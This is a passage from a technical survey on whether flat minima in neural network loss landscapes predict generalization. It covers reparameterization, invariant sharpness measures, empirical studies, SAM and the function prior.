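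One measure of flatness is the **worst rise in loss** within a fixed distance of the solution, say 0.1. If we shrink the first layer until its weights, written as one vector, have length 0.1, that region includes a point where the layer is all zeros. The network ignores its input there, so the worst loss is high. Dinh and colleagues could not show the same for a version of the measure that searches only in randomly chosen directions.

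### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling moves the weights to a different point in the same space. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish this from a change of coordinates, which gives every point a new label. If θ = g(η), the curvature at a minimum in the new coordinate η is the old curvature times the square of g's derivative. Suppose a loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2, both with curvature 1:

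| Coordinate | Curvature at the first minimum | Curvature at the second minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | 1 | 1 |
| η = ln θ | 1 | 4 |
| η = e^θ | 0.14 | 0.018 |

The second minimum is sharper than the first in logarithmic coordinates but flatter in exponential coordinates. A change of coordinates can therefore make a minimum flatter without limit, which rescaling an ordinary ReLU network cannot do.

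Some of these changes are common in practice. Weight normalization writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s sets its length. The length of v doesn't affect the network's output, so multiplying v by 10 divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness is uninformative about generalization until one specifies the parameters and justifies the choice. They add that measures of how strongly a function responds to its inputs have a similar problem, because they depend on how one records the inputs.

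### Measures that ignore rescaling

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure changes relative to the size of each weight. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when the relative changes, taken together as a vector, have length at most ρ. In the a·b model, changing a to a(1 + u) and b to b(1 + v) at a perfect fit gives the loss

½((1 + u)(1 + v) − 1)²

which no longer contains a or b. The Hessian with respect to u and v is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at every perfect fit, with eigenvalues 0 and 2. For ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness is 0.011 everywhere, whereas the ordinary worst rise is far higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

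Kwon and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights does not change adaptive sharpness, provided the rescaling preserves the loss. But networks have other symmetries. A transformer's attention layers compare tokens using two matrices, the queries and the keys, and *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that rotating both matrices together leaves the comparison unchanged. Suppose, for example, that the output is p·q, where p and q are vectors with two entries, and the target is 1. At p = q = (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both ordinary and relative changes. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives p = q = (0.71, 0.71), where the largest eigenvalue is still 2 for ordinary changes but falls to 1 for relative changes.

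A small relative change in a weight is an absolute change in its logarithm, so adaptive sharpness is close to ordinary sharpness in logarithmic coordinates. These coordinates handle rescaling well, but we still have to choose them.

Relative flatness, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, has a clearer connection to predictions. It looks at one layer with weights w, which receives features φ from the layers below. If the layer has a single output, the measure is ‖w‖² times the trace of the Hessian for w. For the weight b in the a·b model, this is b²a² = 1 at every perfect fit. The measure is based on the identity

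(w + wA)φ = w(φ + Aφ)

where A is a small matrix. A proportional change in the weights has the same effect as a change in the features, so low relative flatness (the name is confusing, since low values mean flat) means that the loss barely rises when the features change a little. This implies good predictions only if the training examples represent the data well and the correct label stays the same for nearby features. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) similarly interprets invariant sharpness as robustness to changes in a network's internal representations.

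Relative flatness can also distinguish functions that the ordinary Hessian cannot. In the linear example with input (1, 1) and target 2, the weights (1, 1) and (5, −3) have the same Hessian, but their relative flatness is 4 and 68, respectively. Rescaling whole layers or most single neurons does not change the measure. Rescaling the neurons that feed the chosen layer does, unless the spread of their outputs is standardized first.

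The Fisher-Rao norm goes further. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks without biases and with L hidden layers, its square is

(L + 1)² × average of (f · ∂ℓ/∂f)²

where f is the output (a single number here) and ℓ the loss. The weights have dropped out, so any two settings of the same architecture that give the same function have the same norm. Unfortunately, little about simplicity is left either. With absolute-value loss, ∂ℓ/∂f is 1 or −1, and the norm only measures the typical size of the output. A smooth function and a jagged one with the same average squared output get the same value.

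### Measures that survive a change of coordinates

Kristiadi and colleagues obtain invariance by replacing the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where G is a metric, a rule for measuring the length of small parameter changes at each point. In the example with two minima, switching from θ to ln θ raises the curvature at θ = 2 from 1 to 4, but it also raises the squared length of a unit step from 1 to 4, so the ratio remains 1. The eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are therefore the same in all coordinates if G is transformed correctly.

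This works for any metric, so invariance doesn't determine which one to use. It also doesn't remove the effect of rescaling, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to other work. If G is the ordinary Euclidean metric on the weights, (10, 0.1) is still much sharper than (1, 1).

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix as G and proves that the resulting sharpness is the same for equivalent parameters. This matrix measures how much a parameter change alters the network's predictions. But as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network has no inverse. In the a·b model with squared loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at every perfect fit if we treat the target as the output plus noise of variance 1, and both have determinant zero. Leaving out the direction with eigenvalue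 zero gives a ratio of exactly 1. The two matrices are also equal at perfect fits of larger models if one computes both on the training inputs, so the trace only counts the independent constraints from the data. Practitioners usually make the matrix invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, but then sharpness again differs between equivalent weights. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1).

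Another approach merges all equivalent settings of the weights into a single point. In the a·b model, the merged space is the line of possible products ab, and all the perfect fits become the point 1. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on such a space and proves two results for squared loss:

1. If SGD on the merged space is stable at a perfect fit, the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size. Stable here means that small deviations do not grow on average.
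2. Under further assumptions about the first layer, a small trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs.

Together they connect the step size to the smoothness of the function. However, the merged space also needs a metric, and training updates the original weights.

| Measure | Value in the a·b model | Unchanged by | Can change under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
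| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | a² + b² | rotating queries and keys together | rescaling, most changes of coordinates |
| Adaptive sharpness (as an eigenvalue) | 2 | rescaling | rotating queries and keys, most changes of coordinates |
| Relative flatness of b | 1 | rescaling, after standardizing features | most changes of coordinates |
| Squared Fisher-Rao norm, absolute-value loss | 4 | any change of weights that keeps the function | nonlinear changes of coordinates |
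| Largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H, Euclidean metric on the weights | a² + b² | changes of coordinates, if G changes too | rescaling |

### How flat can a function be?

Rescaling can raise the sharpness of the a·b model without limit but cannot lower it below 2, its value at (1, 1). In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) use this asymmetry to limit what follows from Dinh and colleagues' result. Rescaling proves that a network with good predictions can be sharp, but not that one with bad predictions can be flat.

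Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, turn the lower limit into a measure. They take the smallest trace of the Hessian that rescaling the layers can reach. If T₁, …, T_D are the parts of the trace that belong to the D layers, the minimum is

D × (T₁ × ⋯ × T_D)^(1/D)

In the a·b model, T₁ = b² and T₂ = a², so the result is 2 at every perfect fit.

However, two networks can compute the same function without being rescaled copies of each other. For example, a linear network with three hidden units that contribute x, x and −x, where every weight is 1 or −1, outputs x. So does a network with one active unit and two units whose weights are all zero. The first network's minimum sharpness is 6 and the second's is 2, because the two units that cancel each other still add curvature. To get a property of the function, one has to minimize sharpness over all the weights that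 produce it. For two-layer linear networks with white inputs, this minimum is a multiple of the nuclear norm.

Even then, the result depends on the architecture. When a model represents the function 8x and the only training input is x = 1, the trace is 1 if the model has a single weight. The smallest possible trace is 16 if the model is a product of two weights and 48 if it is a product of three. The result also depends on the measure of sharpness. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that in two-factor models the scaled trace is smallest only when the factors are balanced, while the largest eigenvalue can also reach its minimum when they are unbalanced.

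Under logistic loss, the lower limit disappears if only the predicted classes matter. Qiao and Wang take n evenly spaced training points on a line and give them arbitrary labels. They construct a two-layer ReLU network that outputs γ or −γ at each point, with the correct sign. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For n = 100, this expression is 0.0004 at γ = 20 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30. A network that has memorized random labels can therefore be arbitrarily flat. By contrast, earlier work showed that fitting noisy labels exactly under squared loss requires a sharp solution. In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size didn't converge to these flat but overfitted networks, especially when there were many training points.

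### Training uses particular coordinates

Dinh and colleagues argue that rewriting a family of functions in other parameters should not affect how well any of them generalizes. This is true of each function, but rewriting can change which function training produces. In the linear example with input (1, 1) and target 2, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 1). If we instead write the first weight as w₁ = 3u₁ and train u₁ and w₂, the model can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent from zero reaches w = (1.8, 0.2). For the new input (1, 0), the prediction changes from 1 to 1.8.

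Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the metric. When the model is reparameterized, ordinary gradient descent still measures its steps by Euclidean length in the new parameters, which amounts to using a different metric on the original weights. Training would follow the same path as before if one also transformed the metric and took very small steps, but standard software does not transform the metric.

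Ordinary sharpness therefore matters to training even though it is not invariant. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent is stable at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), and a measure that gives both points the same value cannot explain the difference. The rise of sharpness to 2/η, which Damian and colleagues analyzed, also concerns the Hessian in the coordinates that gradient descent uses. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves a stronger effect, that two variants of gradient descent move along the set of minima toward a smaller largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without any noise. One variant takes steps that all have the same length, and the other minimizes the square root of the loss (measured from its minimum).

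The optimizer also suggests a metric for G⁻¹H, which is the Euclidean metric for gradient descent and one built from the squared gradients for Adam. Kristiadi and colleagues measured sharpness with these metrics and found that Adam reached much sharper minima than SGD.

But an effect on training is not necessarily a preference for simple functions. In the a·b model, the step size only affects which parameters training finds for the same function. Vardi notes that it is often hard to tell what a bias toward flat minima implies for the functions networks learn, because many sets of parameters give the same function.

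### Volume needs a prior

The infinite volumes in Dinh and colleagues' theorem arise because ordinary volume counts distant regions of weight space as much as nearby ones. Measuring volume with a prior probability distribution avoids this, because the total probability is 1. The measured volume also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, provided the prior is transformed along with them.

For example, let θ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model computes one function when θ is below 0.1 and another when it is above. The first function has probability 0.1. In the coordinate η = θ², it occupies only 1 percent of the length, from 0 to 0.01. But the transformed prior has density 1/(2√η), which is high near zero, so that interval still has probability 0.1. In the same way, a change of coordinates does not change the function prior P(f).

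Reparameterization changes the height of a probability density, because density is probability per unit of volume and the units change, so the point of highest density can move. Kristiadi and colleagues show that it stays in place if one measures volume with a metric and transforms the metric along with the parameters.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the description-length argument is invariant for a similar reason, if both distributions change together. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem arose when researchers moved from this divergence to flatness, which is not invariant. PAC-Bayes bounds keep the divergence and include both sharpness and the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that this makes the bounds more robust to rescaling, because a rescaling that lowers one term often raises the other. In weight normalization, for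 example, multiplying v by 10 divides its curvature by 100 but multiplies its squared length by 100. In the a·b model the two terms don't offset each other, because sharpness and squared length are both a² + b².

The prior still has to be chosen. A uniform distribution over η would give the first function a probability of 0.01, and that probability would be the same in every other coordinate system. For a neural network, the distribution of the random initial weights is a natural candidate because training uses it.

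### Coordinates and programming languages

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice of programming language. Few people regard this as fatal, because the choice has a limited effect. A program in one language can start with an interpreter for another. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, switching languages lengthens the shortest program for any object, however complex, by at most 10,000 bits.

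Program length somewhat resembles flatness. Adding useless instructions can make a program as long as you like, but it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job. Similarly, rescaling can make a solution sharper without limit but can flatten it only up to a limit. The programming language and the parameterization also both have to be chosen before seeing the data, as does the code that a sender and receiver share.

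But a change of coordinates has no such fixed limit. Under the precision argument, a weight that can vary by Δw takes −log₂ Δw bits to specify. Switching from w to ln w adds log₂ w bits, which is 0 bits for a weight of 1, about 10 for a weight of 1,000 and about 20 for a weight of a million. Even a change that at most doubles or halves small distances can add or remove one bit per weight, or a billion bits for a network with a billion weights.

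The difference arises because a program can include instructions for changing coordinates, which add to its length only once. "Take the exponential of each number" is a short instruction. The flatness formula uses whatever coordinates it is given and leaves out the bits needed to specify them. A fairer count would add the length of the instructions to the bits for the weights. A minimum that is flat in easily described coordinates would then still have a short description, but coordinates designed to flatten one particular complicated network could take as many bits to describe as they save.

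The comparison also fails because changing the programming language affects only the measured complexity of a finished network, while training in different coordinates can produce a network with different predictions, as it did when the weights (1, 1) became (1.8, 0.2).

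## When do flatter networks generalize better?

Flatter networks generalize better in some comparisons, worse in others and no differently in many. The relation is strongest among convolutional image classifiers trained in similar ways. It often disappears when the networks use different data augmentation or start from a pretrained model, and sharper networks sometimes generalize better to test data unlike the training data. Theoretical results are also mixed. The flattest solutions provably generalize for some losses and architectures, but for others a network that has only memorized its training examples can be as flat as any.

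### Evidence from small networks

Networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data than networks trained with small batches. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that the large-batch networks had also ended at sharper minima. The description-length argument predicts that networks at sharper minima will do worse on new data, but batch size affects training in several ways, so sharpness may not have caused the extra errors.

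To look for a general pattern, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of small networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, varying settings such as the learning rate and the network's width and depth. Some measures of sharpness correlated strongly with generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in the same year that averages over many settings can hide failures. A measure that ranks networks correctly when the learning rate varies but wrongly when the width varies may still look good on average. They wanted a measure to predict well across all settings before anyone relied on it.

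### Larger networks and unfamiliar data

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern holds for larger datasets and for transformers. They mostly used adaptive sharpness, which does not change when the weights are rescaled, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates with test error from the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too.

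Their measure of correlation, Kendall's τ, is computed over every pair of networks. A pair counts as an agreement if the sharper network has the higher test error, and τ is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. At τ = 0.5, the flatter network has the lower test error in 75 percent of pairs, and at τ = −0.5 in 25 percent.

Since scaling up a classifier's scores can make it look flatter without changing any prediction, Andriushchenko and colleagues computed sharpness both from the raw scores and from scores normalized to a standard spread. These are some of their correlations, each for one size of perturbation:

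| Networks | Test data | Worst case, raw | Worst case, normalized | Average case, raw | Average case, normalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 | −0.55 | 0.46 |
| Transformers pretrained on a larger image collection | ImageNet | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | ImageNet-R | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
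| Fine-tuned CLIP | ImageNet-A | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | HANS, shared words | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
| Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.68 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.11 |

The first row covers 56 vision transformers with test errors between 21.8 and 37.2 percent. Their correlation of 0.46 is the best result for flatness in the table and means that the flatter network was better in 73 percent of pairs. But the same measure gave −0.11 for the transformers that had been pretrained on more images. Changing the size of the perturbation could also reverse the sign. For the ResNets, making the perturbation four times larger raised the raw worst-case correlation from −0.36 to 0.25. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing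 the results can therefore find evidence that flatter networks generalize better or that they generalize worse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared CLIP, a network pretrained to match images to captions, with 71 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness was only weakly related to errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the sharper versions usually did better. The learning rate probably explains this. High learning rates led to flatter solutions, but they also made larger changes to the features CLIP had originally learned from data far more varied than ImageNet.

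The 50 copies of the language model BERT were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and differed only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on MNLI, the dataset for that task. HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. On the part of HANS that tests this shortcut, the copies' error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent. So they had learned different rules that fit the same data about equally well, and this is where flatness would be most useful if it could identify the better rule. Worst-case sharpness barely helped to identify it, and by average-case sharpness the sharper copies tended to do better.

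To find out why older results had been more favorable to flatness, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test error, but sharpness predicted test error poorly across groups with different settings. Among the transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error even within a group. In both architectures, higher learning rates gave flatter networks. If a high learning rate also improves a ResNet's predictions in some other way, flatness will correlate with accuracy without causing it.

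### Different problems need different measures

The diagonal linear network, in which each weight is a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, shows why no single measure works everywhere. For uncorrelated inputs and a suitable scaling of the perturbations, Andriushchenko and colleagues derived that average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two settings of the weights:

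- (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a largest value of 1.
- (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has a sum of 1.6 and a largest value of 0.4.

The sparse setting is flatter on average, and the even one is flatter in the worst case. Which predicts better depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many. When the true rule used 20 of the 200 inputs, the average-case measure ranked trained networks well, with τ around 0.8. But choosing that measure required knowing the rule was sparse.

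### When the flattest networks include memorizers

Flatness can fail to correlate with generalization just because some networks that generalize well are sharp, and Dinh and colleagues had already shown by rescaling that such networks exist. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked the more useful question of whether the flattest networks always generalize well. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and studied a simple task in which each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

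Among two-layer ReLU networks without biases that fit the training data perfectly, the flattest ones all generalize once the number of examples n exceeds roughly d log d. Their error on new inputs is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

Adding biases to the hidden units changes the result. A hidden unit can then compute

relu(xᵢ·x − (d − 1))

for a training example xᵢ. If x = xᵢ, the product xᵢ·x is d and the unit's output is 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the product is at most d − 2 and the output is 0. With one such unit for each training example, the network can give every example its correct label and output 0 for everything else. Without a bias this is impossible, because any unit with non-zero weights is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs.

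This memorizing network is also as flat as a perfect fit can be. With their squared loss, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared gradient of the output. If only one hidden unit is active on an example, with output h and outgoing weight w, then wh = ±1 and the squared gradient is w²(d + 1) + h², where the 1 comes from the bias. Its minimum is 2√(d + 1), reached when the two terms are equal. Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect fit can have a smaller squared gradient, however many units are active. For d = 30, the smallest possible trace is therefore 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorizing network has this trace, and so does a network with four active units that computes the correct product for every input.

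They then trained networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM with one example per step:

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest fits generalize? | Did the network trained with SAM generalize? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | Yes, if the training inputs are varied enough | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

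Batch normalization here divides each hidden unit's activity by its typical size over the training set, and layer normalization divides the activities for each input by their combined length. In the network with biases only, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its predictions were much worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalization, memorizing solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that generalizes almost perfectly, so something other than the final sharpness must have made the difference.

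### Confident classifiers look flat

Under logistic loss, a memorizing network can become flatter without limit, as Qiao and Wang showed with networks that fit arbitrary labels. This happens because of the curvature of the loss. If a classifier gives the correct class probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Once p is close to 1 for a training example, that example adds almost nothing to the Hessian, and flatness no longer restricts what the network does near that example. The squared loss ½(f − y)², by contrast, has a second derivative of 1 at every output.

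Confidence may also explain some of the negative correlations in the table. For the transformers trained on ImageNet, normalizing the scores changed the worst-case correlation from −0.42 to 0.08.

Flatness does restrict the network where it is unsure. Qiao and Wang consider networks with a single input and call a training point uncertain if its score lies between −γ and γ. They prove that between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, flatness limits how much the slope of the learned function can change in total. The limit is tightest in the middle and disappears toward the ends. It is proportional to

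n/(n_γ × Γ(γ)), where Γ(γ) = e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ))²

and n_γ is the number of uncertain points. If half the points have scores between −1 and 1, this factor is about 10. If only a tenth have scores between −5 and 5, it is about 1,500, and the limit hardly constrains anything.

They also connect flatness to the error on new labels. If a flat network's expected loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly, then its excess loss inside the uncertain range shrinks like n^(−2/5), so ten times as much data makes it about 2.5 times smaller. No method can guarantee a faster rate for functions of this kind. The result also requires bounded scores and a network that fits the labels in that range at least as well as the true rule does.

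In the experiments, gradient descent learned simpler and smoother functions with large steps than with small ones. The true scores always lay between −1 and 1, so no label was close to certain. This makes the setting favorable for the theorem, much more so than an image classifier that assigns probabilities near 1 to almost all its training images.

### Smoother data and a disputed exception

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, obtained a more encouraging result for multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. They assume Gaussian inputs, squared error loss, and two-layer networks with ReLU or similar units. They prove that rescaling cannot make every bad network flat. If the hidden units of a ReLU network point away from the relevant directions, the trace is about √n times the minimum even after the most favorable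 rescaling, or about 100 times the minimum with 10,000 examples.

They also prove that every perfect fit whose trace is close to the minimum generalizes, if the network can represent the true rule almost exactly and the labels have very little noise. The permitted noise is smaller than 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units and n is the number of examples. With the 5,000 units and 500 examples in their experiments, 1/√(mn) is about 0.0006. The flattest fits in the experiments predicted well when the label was a sum of several one-direction rules. When it was a single such rule, they predicted well with most activations but not with ReLU.

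Vardhan and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues' memorizing networks depend on inputs made of 1s and −1s, and that their own theorems also extend to networks with biases. This argument is hard to accept. Suppose each example has 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates. A typical training example then has length about 10, while the projection of any other example onto its direction has a standard deviation of 1. A unit that computes this projection with a bias of −8 is active on its own example and practically no others. A network with one such unit per example memorizes the data and can reach the same minimum trace as before.

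Their analysis also assumes that the hidden units' activities vary substantially over random inputs, which seems to exclude such units. The theorem then applies only to networks whose units respond to typical inputs. Flatness separates good fits from bad ones among those networks, but it does not by itself rule out networks that memorize.

### Sharper and more accurate image classifiers

Explicit regularization should make networks flatter if flatness is the reason it works. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that it usually made them sharper. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from ten random seeds and used the same initial weights and data order for every method. Lower values of relative flatness mean a flatter network:

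| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularization | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were also the sharpest. Their probabilities were better calibrated, and they performed better on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but not on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. There, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 percent and slightly lowered the Fisher-Rao norm.

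Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign that the learned function is more complex or more tightly constrained, which need not be bad. They tested this on two classes arranged in concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the trained networks became sharper but still classified every test point correctly. The sharpness reflected the narrow gap between the classes, not memorization.

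However, another of their experiments makes this reading doubtful for the image classifiers. Networks that had memorized random labels had a relative flatness of 47, about a hundredth of the value for the best classifiers. If relative flatness measured complexity, these networks would count as very simple, even though they had memorized thousands of arbitrary labels.

Confidence is a better explanation for the jump in the table. The unregularized networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, so the probability p they gave the correct class was about 0.9999, and p(1 − p) was about 0.0001. Networks trained with augmentation see altered images at every step, and these did not fit all the original training images. At p = 0.97, p(1 − p) is 0.029, almost 300 times larger. A difference in confidence of this size could produce most of the jump, whatever the shapes of the learned functions.

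### Does generalization need flatness?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with the same measure. They used grokking, the delayed generalization that Yunis also observed on modular addition, to see what changes when a network goes from memorizing to generalizing. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the relative flatness measure stayed high during memorization and fell sharply when generalization began. Neural collapse, in which a classifier's features tend to gather at one point per class, began earlier.

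Since timing alone cannot establish a cause, they also intervened. They trained networks on the usual loss minus a multiple of relative flatness, which rewards sharp solutions:

- A ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 78 percent without the reward for sharpness.
- A vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, reached about 38 percent instead of 43.

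When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. An intervention against neural collapse did not reduce accuracy. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) objects that their measure of collapse mixes several properties of collapse, but this objection doesn't affect their conclusion about flatness.

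These experiments show that pushing a network toward sharpness can harm it, but not that generalization requires flatness. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gets 60 percent right while being pushed toward sharpness still does far better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. The intervention may also harm accuracy for a reason other than sharpness. Han and colleagues note that cross-entropy makes predictions more certain, while their added term works only when predictions are uncertain. Rewarding sharpness therefore also rewards uncertain predictions on the training data, which could lower accuracy by itself.

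The results of Mason-Williams and colleagues are direct evidence against the claim that networks must be flat to generalize well, because their sharpest networks classified 91 percent of test images correctly and their flattest 72 percent. The two studies are easier to reconcile if relative flatness partly measures uncertainty. A network can be uncertain because augmentation has kept it from memorizing, which helps it generalize, or because a competing term in the loss has kept it from learning, which does not. Han and colleagues also limit their claim to cases that meet the conditions Petzka and colleagues set for relative flatness, such as representative training data, and add that earlier attempts to make networks flatter on purpose had not substantially improved generalization.

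### Why SAM helps

SAM often improves accuracy, which looks like evidence for flatness. But Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the networks it produced were often sharper than those from ordinary training. They also varied SAM's radius ρ on CIFAR-10:

| Radius ρ | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.0% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 75 |
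| 0.25 | 83.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 4,156 |

At the smallest radius, SAM made the network flatter and slightly more accurate. The largest gain came with a much sharper network, but another network that was almost as sharp did worse than one trained ordinarily. Accuracy depends on the radius, but the sharpness of the final solution doesn't explain the effect.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the network robust in the directions in which SAM perturbs the weights, even if other measures of sharpness rise. Another possibility is that SAM favors certain features. When Wen and colleagues trained their network with batch normalization, the first-layer weight vector for each of the two relevant inputs had a length of about 42, while none for an irrelevant input exceeded 5.7. They proved that near-minimal sharpness leads to this focus on the relevant inputs in that architecture,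 but they have no such explanation for SAM's success with layer normalization.

### Which comparisons are informative

Whether flatter networks generalize better depends most on the loss function. Under squared loss, the curvature does not fade as the fit improves, and most of the theorems linking flatness to better generalization apply to this case. With cross-entropy, comparisons should at least be between networks that are about equally confident on their training data. Normalizing the scores helps with this but is not enough, since Andriushchenko and colleagues still found weak and negative correlations between flatness and generalization after doing so.

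Flatness has predicted generalization most reliably among ResNets trained with the same data and augmentation and tested on images like those they trained on. Even there, researchers should hold the learning rate fixed before crediting flatness with better generalization. For transformers, fine-tuned models, or test data that differ from the training data, the evidence does not justify preferring the flatter network.

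The theorems also concern the flattest possible fits, while training usually stops somewhere else. The step size only keeps sharpness below a ceiling, and a network below that ceiling may be far from the flattest fit. Even the flattest fit may memorize its examples if its hidden units can respond to one example at a time. Flatness is therefore evidence that a network has learned a general rule only if there is a separate reason to think it has not memorized in this way.

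## Is volume in parameter space a better measure of simplicity?

Volume has a clear advantage over flatness because it depends on the function a network computes, not on the particular weights that produce it. In tests on image classifiers, it also predicted errors on new data where flatness did not. But nobody can measure volume directly in a large network, and gradient descent does not choose functions by volume alone. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent finds much better classifiers than a random draw from all those that fit the training data perfectly.

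### Counting every setting that gives a function

The function prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights give the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ gives f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is usually the distribution of the random initial weights, and the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ give f and 0 if they don't. The integral adds up the probability of all the weights that give f, wherever they are, whereas the Hessian describes a single point. Researchers mostly calculate P(f) for classifiers on a fixed list of inputs, so f is a list of labels. A function with exact real-valued outputs would usually have probability zero. In the a·b model, for example, the curve ab = 1 has no area.

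Suppose a linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) matter, and both weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian. All three labels are positive when both weights are positive, so this function has P(f) = 1/4. The labels (+, −, +) require a positive w₁, a negative w₂ and |w₁| > |w₂|, which has probability 1/8. No weights give (+, +, −).

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give three positive labels, so they have the same P(f), 1/4. But if the only training example is (1, 0) with a positive label, the largest curvature of the logistic loss is 0.2 at (1, 1) and 0.000045 at (10, 10).

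Now suppose someone draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training set S perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a kept network computes f is

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

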